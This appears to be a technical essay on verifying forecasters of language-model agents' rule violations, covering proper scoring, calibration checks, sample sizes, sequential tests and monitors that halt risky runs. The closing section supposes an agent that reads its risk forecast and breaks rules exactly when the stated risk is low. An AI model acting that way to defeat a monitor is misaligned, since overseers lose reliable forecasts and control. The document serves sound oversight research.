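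In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether larger models drift less. They tested four model families, ranging from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming problems. As the text went on, the log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy on the models' own text kept rising.

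Larger models narrowed the gap between entropy and log loss very little for prose. The gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Reducing the gap tenfold would take 10 billion times the scale at a power of −0.1 and about 2,000 times at −0.3.

Cao, Valiant and Liang offer an explanation based on rare words. Suppose a model goes off course whenever it produces a word that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the nth most common word falls as 1/nᵅ, the chance of producing such a word falls with the amount of training data m as

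m^(1/α − 1)

For prose, α is about 1, so the chance hardly falls. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives a power of −0.33, close to the measured power. With only three datasets, the match could be a coincidence. An agent's commands may resemble code more than prose, which would help simulators. But none of these studies measured drift in simulated agent runs, and the models they used are well behind current ones.

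Developers can keep long outputs coherent by lowering the *temperature* (which makes likely words even more likely), excluding the least likely words, or training the model to follow instructions. In these experiments, lower temperature and instruction training both reduced entropy but worsened log loss, and some of the largest instruction-trained models ended up with too little entropy.

That tradeoff can be serious for a forecaster of violations. At a temperature of 0.8, a 5% chance of a violation at one step becomes 2.5%, and the chance of at least one violation in ten independent steps falls from 40% to 22%. Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely options whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, would remove the violation altogether at a threshold of 95%. A log score computed from the original probabilities then does not measure the quality of the rollouts the evaluator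 uses.

Both teams prove that one can calibrate the entropy without worsening the log loss, but neither exact procedure is practical. The newer procedure needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every step and every possible next token.

Drift can be small in simpler settings. Cao, Xie and colleagues had their networks simulate human choices in 16 tasks, with each network's earlier choices fed back to it as input. The average log-likelihood of these simulated choices differed from that of real people's choices by only 0.031 nats. Most of these tasks offer only a few options at each step, which probably leaves less room for error to build up.

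### Proper scores for full trajectories

No published study appears to have asked a forecaster for a distribution over a language-model agent's full action sequences and then scored it with a strictly proper rule. *Agent Behavior Maps* comes closest, with an experiment on eight models. Each divergence it measures directly is the difference between two average log scores on the same runs, one for the agent's own probabilities and one for another model's. But each model's probabilities were for its own actions and were not forecasts of another's, so the results show only how well a model can stand in for a forecaster without being trained to predict the agent.

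The networks of human choice did receive a log score on whole sequences, but the sequences came from people.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose a "Trajectory Proper Score" for language-model agents. The forecast it judges is a probability of eventual success at each step, though, not a distribution over actions. If Fₜ is the probability stated at step t and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

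∑ₜ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y)

where S is any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no outcome and the weights wₜ are positive. If the evaluator fixes the weights in advance, only the true probability of success at every step reaches the best expected score. Rank measures have no such property, and in their experiments recalibrating the probabilities changed this score substantially while leaving the rank measures almost the same.

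The default weights break that condition when runs vary in length. They emphasise early steps and add up to 1 within each run, so a given step counts for more in a short run than in a long one. Dividing the log score by episode length has the same effect. If half the runs succeed after 10 steps and half fail after 40, a forecaster scores best at step one by stating a 79% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%. Using the same weight for step t in every run would remove the incentive to misstate the chance.

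Raghu and colleagues also score runs that hit a step limit before the outcome is known. Ideally, the evaluator would weight success and failure by the chance that the run would have succeeded with more steps. Without an estimate of that chance, they count the run as a failure. The score then rewards accurate forecasts of the probability of succeeding within the limit, which is the right target if the agent will face the same limit in use.

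## How to verify an episode forecaster

Published methods cover most of the checks an evaluator needs, and a five-step procedure can combine them. Proofs or experiments support some parts of the procedure, while others are reasoned proposals for adapting the methods to agents.

| Step | Rests on published results | Reasoned proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the format | How to score forecasts with a fixed cut-off | Making every way a run can end an outcome |
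| 2. Choose events and pre-ranks | Any function of a trajectory can serve | The particular functions suggested for agents |
| 3. Score the forecasts | Which scores are proper, and how to correct for few rollouts | Which scores to combine |
| 4. Check calibration | Separate checks by checkpoint and by agent | Restarting the test for each agent version |
| 5. Break the dependence | Shuffling numerical rollouts | Shuffling runs of unequal length |

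### Fix the format and the endings

Before the first episode, the evaluator and the forecaster agree whether a forecast will be a probability for every possible next action after any history or a fixed number of rollouts per task. They also agree on the action categories, the definition of a violation and the step limit. Otherwise, someone could later choose whichever version makes a forecast look better.

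Runs differ in length, so "stop" has to be one of the actions. If an agent finishes at step 12 of an allowed 50, the record shows "ended" for the other 38 steps. These steps add nothing to a forecaster's log score, because a finished run is certain to stay finished.

To handle runs that reach the limit, *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) has the evaluator leave the forecast unchanged up to the limit and merge all the probability beyond it into one outcome, "cut off". A proper score stays proper for the merged forecast, but it can't test the probabilities the forecaster assigned to individual later steps.

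The time of the first violation needs the same treatment. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows that versions of the CRPS and the log score remain valid when the evaluator replaces every time beyond the limit with the limit itself, in both the forecast and the record. The evaluator can also validly score forecasts of a median, but not of a mean, because two forecasters may agree on everything up to step 50 and still have means of 60 and 600. The evaluator can't tell from 50-step runs which mean is right.

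Crashes and interventions are harder to handle. The method of Raghu and colleagues for unfinished runs assumes that, given the record so far, whether a run is interrupted does not depend on its outcome. A fixed step limit meets this condition, but a monitor that halts suspicious runs does not. Technical faults can violate it too. In the ALFWorld test of Llama-3.1-8B by Lin and colleagues, one slow call to the game's planner ended all 32 episodes in a round. The team lost three of 16 rounds this way, so the remaining data underrepresents situations where the planner is slow. It is safer to count "crashed" as an outcome and keep those runs in the data.

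### Choose events before seeing outcomes

Four features are useful for many agents: whether any violation occurs, when the first one occurs, the longest run of consecutive errors, and how often the agent repeats its previous action. The longest run reflects how errors cluster, and the repetition rate reflects loops, such as the 81 turns an agent spent waiting for a reply.

Some pre-ranks nearly duplicate each other. In forecasts of European wind speeds, Allen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the ranks from two pre-ranks that both measure the average level. An evaluator can calculate these correlations on old runs and drop one pre-rank from each highly correlated pair. The evaluator should write down the final list before the outcomes arrive, because the number of checks determines how strict each one must be.

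### Score the forecasts

If the forecaster supplies probabilities, the log score of the whole trajectory is the natural choice. If it supplies only rollouts, the evaluator can use the energy score together with a score for dependence, such as the variogram score for numerical records or the Brier score for a chosen event. The evaluator should also include a marginal score, because both joint scores missed the error that caused the largest loss in the solar-power simulation.

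A small number of rollouts biases the plain estimates. Suppose a share p̂ of m rollouts contains the event. The Brier score of p̂ is on average p(1 − p)/m higher than the score of the forecaster's actual probability p. The "fair" version removes this excess:

(p̂ − y)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1)

A correct 5% forecast gets an average plain score of 0.052 instead of 0.0475 when it is estimated from ten rollouts. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair estimators so that forecasts with different numbers of rollouts can be compared.

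The direction of the bias depends on the score. According to *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026), the uncorrected CRPS rewards overconfident forecasts, whereas *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) found that a log score estimated from few samples favours forecasts that are too spread out. The corrections assume that the rollouts are independent draws. If a language model is asked to list ten different ways a run might go, its answers aren't independent, because each one depends on those before it.

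### Check calibration in separate groups

The evaluator checks each chosen event and pre-rank over all episodes, then repeats the check at fixed steps and for each version of the agent. At each step, the most useful figure is the average forecast minus the observed rate, reported with the number of runs still going. The report should include small groups even though their figures are noisy. Lin and colleagues left groups of fewer than 30 runs out of one summary, which removed the two steps with the largest errors.

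Separate checks of each agent version matter because a predictor's error can depend on how good the agent is. Across the ten models in Cao's audit, the predictor tended to overstate the chance of success more for models with lower success rates (rank correlation −0.79). An agent update that lowers the success rate could therefore make a well-calibrated predictor too optimistic.

If the forecast will decide whether to stop a run in progress, the evaluator also needs to compare runs of the same task by the same agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task nine times out of ten and another only once in ten. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50,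 because all ten runs get the same forecast.

On full benchmarks, such a predictor reached an AUROC of up to 0.945 without looking at the runs. It could help an operator decide which tasks to give the agent, but not which runs to stop. When the team replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget, early stopping became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, while the early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

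### Break the dependence and score again

Next, the evaluator rescores the rollouts after shuffling them, which removes the dependence between steps, and after sorting them, which makes that dependence as strong as possible. If shuffling hardly changes the score, either the forecast contains little useful dependence or there is too little data to tell.

When rollouts differ in length, ordinary shuffling could make a finished rollout start again. One solution is to shuffle values at each step only among the rollouts still running. This preserves each rollout's length and the frequency of each action at each step.

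If a forecaster supplies probabilities, the evaluator compares its log score with that of the product of its marginals, which can be estimated from rollouts. Any action absent from those rollouts needs a small positive probability, because otherwise a single occurrence would make the comparison forecast's loss infinite.

### Resample tasks and correct for many checks

Steps in one episode share a history, and runs of one task share its difficulty. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over tasks:

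1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Keep every run and every step of each drawn task.
3. Recalculate the result, repeating any fitting or recalibration.
4. Do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If each task has only one run, resampling tasks is the same as resampling episodes. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, resamples tasks because runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. With five runs of each of 15 tasks, *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports that intervals calculated over separate runs are typically about 1.5 times narrower than those over tasks. Refitting the predictor inside every resample also matters. When Lin and colleagues did this, the intervals for their two main fitted predictors roughly doubled in width.

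Two forecasters should be scored on the same runs, so that the evaluator can bootstrap the difference between their scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this pairing for comparing language models because it removes much of the noise from differences in question difficulty. The bootstrap fails when the sample contains no violations, because every resample also contains none and the interval for the violation rate shrinks to zero.

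Running many checks also produces false alarms. Holm's method corrects for this. With k checks at the 5% level, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. Lin and colleagues made 12 comparisons on HotpotQA, and five were significant before this correction and two after it. The correction has to count every comparison the evaluator made, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for model evaluations, runs all pairwise comparisons instead of only those a user might want to report.

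### How many episodes are enough

More runs of the same tasks help only up to a point. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, consider M tasks with N runs each. If ρ is a task's own violation rate and τ² is the variance of that rate between tasks, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

Increasing N shrinks only the second term. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in half its runs on one task in ten and never on the others. The overall rate is 5%, and runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.47, about the same as in the *ClawsBench* pilot.

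| Design | Standard error of the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 1.5 percentage points |
| 40 tasks, five runs each | 2.6 percentage points |
| 40 tasks, unlimited runs | 2.4 percentage points |

Two hundred single runs are better than any number of runs on 40 tasks. To estimate the rate to within two percentage points either way with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs about 460 tasks with one run each, or about 260 tasks with five runs each, which is 1,300 runs. (This is for the rate over all the tasks an agent might face. For the rate on a fixed list of tasks, more runs can reduce the error without limit.)

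Checking forecasts of rare violations takes far more data. If an agent's violation rate is 0.1%, the chance that n independent episodes are all clean is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so it takes about 3,000 clean episodes to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If one episode contains a violation, it takes about 4,740 episodes in total.

An agent may well fail this test even if its true violation rate is below the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a violation, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance. Repeated runs of the same tasks may also add almost no evidence. If one task in a thousand always leads to a violation and the others never do, five clean runs of each of 600 tasks provide only as much evidence as 600 episodes, and the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.5%.

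Observing 3,000 episodes without a violation also does not confirm a precise forecast of a rare event. That result is only about 4.5 times as likely under a forecast of one violation in a million episodes as under a forecast of one in 2,000.

For comparing two forecasters, the power formula of Marcotte and colleagues gives a rough plan. To detect a score difference with mean μ and standard deviation σ 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, the evaluator needs about

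n = 6.2 (σ/μ)²

episodes. Suppose 5% of episodes contain a violation, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 0%. On the Brier score, μ is 0.0025 and σ is 0.022, so the evaluator needs about 470 episodes. The log score settles the matter at the first violation, which has an 80% chance of appearing within 32 episodes.

### Check results as they arrive

E-values let an evaluator look at the results after every episode. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) found in simulations that tests based on e-values are competitive in power with tests that need a fixed sample.

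For a yes-or-no event, an e-value can be a bet against the forecast. The evaluator chooses an alternative probability before each episode, then divides the probability it gave the actual outcome by the probability the forecast gave that outcome. These ratios are multiplied across episodes, and the usual threshold of 20 applies to the running product whatever alternatives the evaluator chose.

In the ten-step example, the independent forecast gives a 40% chance of at least one violation. An evaluator who bets on a 5% chance instead multiplies the total by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.59, after each clean episode. Seven clean episodes in a row are enough to pass the threshold of 20 and reject the forecast, and ten are enough if running five checks raises the threshold to 100. A worse guess of 20% delays rejection only a little, to eleven clean episodes at the threshold of 20.

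The guarantee needs adjusting when episodes overlap. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes a method for forecasts whose outcomes arrive late. If the forecaster makes seven more forecasts before the first result arrives, the evaluator divides the episodes into eight interleaved sequences, keeps a running total for each, and averages the highest values they have reached. The threshold rises from 20 to 20 × e × ln 8, or about 113. For several runs of one task, the evaluator could reasonably average their ratios first and multiply only across tasks, since the average also has an expected value of 1 under a correct forecast.

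A running total also shows when a forecast went wrong, even if opposite errors later cancel out in the histogram. In the inflation study by Grob and colleagues, errors clustered in distinct episodes, such as the surge after the pandemic, and tests on the full sample sometimes missed them. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) provides similar tests for comparing two forecasters' scores.

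### Scoring only the bad episodes

Episodes that went badly matter most, but scoring a forecaster only on those episodes rewards predicting a violation every time. Suppose 5% of episodes contain a violation. On those episodes alone, a forecaster who honestly says 5% each time has a Brier score of 0.90, and one who always says 100% has a perfect score of zero. Over all episodes, the honest forecaster scores 0.0475 and the other scores 0.95.

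Giving bad episodes extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. As *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* explains, multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome makes a distorted distribution the best forecast, with each outcome's true probability multiplied by its weight. If bad episodes count ten times as much, the best forecast of a 5% risk becomes

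(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 34%

Selecting tasks before the runs start is harmless because the selection can't depend on the outcome. An evaluator can therefore limit a test to tasks that involve customer data, but limiting it to runs that leaked customer data would be selecting on the outcome.

*Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) compares weighted scores that avoid the problem. One of them, the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, merges all harmless values before scoring. To focus on episodes with three or more violations, the evaluator changes every smaller count to two in both the forecast and the record, then calculates the CRPS as usual. If violations cluster, the clustered forecast has an expected score of 0.380 and the independent forecast 0.399. A forecast of ten violations in every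 episode scores 7.6.

The *outcome-weighted CRPS* scores only bad episodes, using the forecast distribution conditional on the episode being bad. It tests the predicted severity and ignores the predicted frequency. For example, a forecast of ten violations in 40% of episodes would tie with the clustered forecast, despite overstating the risk eightfold. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that adding a strictly proper score for the probability of a bad episode fixes this.

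Allen, Bhend and colleagues recommend the threshold-weighted score, or a related one, for forecasts made of samples, because the outcome-weighted score is undefined when no rollout contains a bad episode, which happens often with rare events. They also introduce PIT histograms restricted to bad outcomes, which compare each observed bad outcome with the forecast distribution of bad outcomes. Comparing it with the full forecast distribution would again favour forecasters that exaggerate the risk.

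### Agents that change or react to the forecast

A calibration result applies to the version of the agent that produced the runs. When a developer updates the model, its instructions or its tools, the evaluator has to find out whether the behaviour changed enough to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several safeguards that would also suit agents. It compares both versions on the same questions, and it compares two samples from the same version to measure how much they differ by chance. It also includes cases with a known change and sets in advance how small a difference must be for two versions to count as equivalent. Setting this threshold lets the evaluator conclude that two versions behave alike, which failing to find a difference would not justify on its own.

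A sequential test should restart with each known update. Otherwise, after a long period of good calibration, the running total may have fallen to 0.001 and would have to grow 20,000-fold to reach a threshold of 20. The evaluator can divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the versions. For example, allowing 1% for each of five versions sets each threshold at 100.

Acting on a forecast can also change the run it describes. Suppose an operator halts every run with a forecast risk above 50%. The halted runs contain no violations, so the highest forecasts look like false alarms. Removing those runs from the data leaves only forecasts of 50% or less to test. Lin and colleagues advise disabling such a control during evaluation or correcting for the selection. Where disabling it is too dangerous, one proposal is to let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue in an isolated copy of the environment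 and count each of them ten times. On average, this gives the same score as letting them all continue, but with more noise.

If the agent can read the forecast, there may be no right answer. For example, if an agent breaks a rule exactly when the stated risk is below 50%, every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. An agent that does whatever the forecast rates as more likely would confirm forecasts of both 0% and 100%, so a perfect score would not show that the forecaster understood the agent. The evaluator should therefore record forecasts where the agent can't read them. If people will use the forecasts to decide whether to intervene in a run, the forecaster should give separate probabilities for the run with and without the intervention.

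### The procedure applied to the ten-step example

Suppose violations cluster, and an evaluator tests the independent forecast on 200 episodes, each from a different task. The table gives the expected number under each distribution.

| Check | Independent forecast | Real episodes | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations at any given step | 10 | 10 | No |
| Total violations | 100 | 100 | No |
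| Episodes with any violation | 80 | 10 | Yes |
| First violation after step one | 70 | 0 | Yes |
| Three or more violations in a row | 0.2 | 10 | Yes |
| Consecutive pairs of violations | 4.5 | 90 | Yes |

Checking at each checkpoint also reveals the problem. After a clean first step, the independent forecast gives the agent a 63% chance of finishing clean, but the agent always does. The gap shrinks over the run to five percentage points before the last step, so an evaluator who checks only late in the run could miss it.

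Sorting is the only one of the two rearrangements that reveals the error, which it does by lowering the expected energy score from 0.195 to 0.150. The log score would also reveal the error, but only if we had a better forecast to compare with.

In this example, two of the simplest checks determine the whole joint distribution. If each step has a violation in 5% of episodes, and only 5% of episodes contain any violation, then the same episodes must have a violation at every step. If 20% of episodes contained a violation, many joint distributions would fit both figures, and the evaluator would need the other checks to choose between them.
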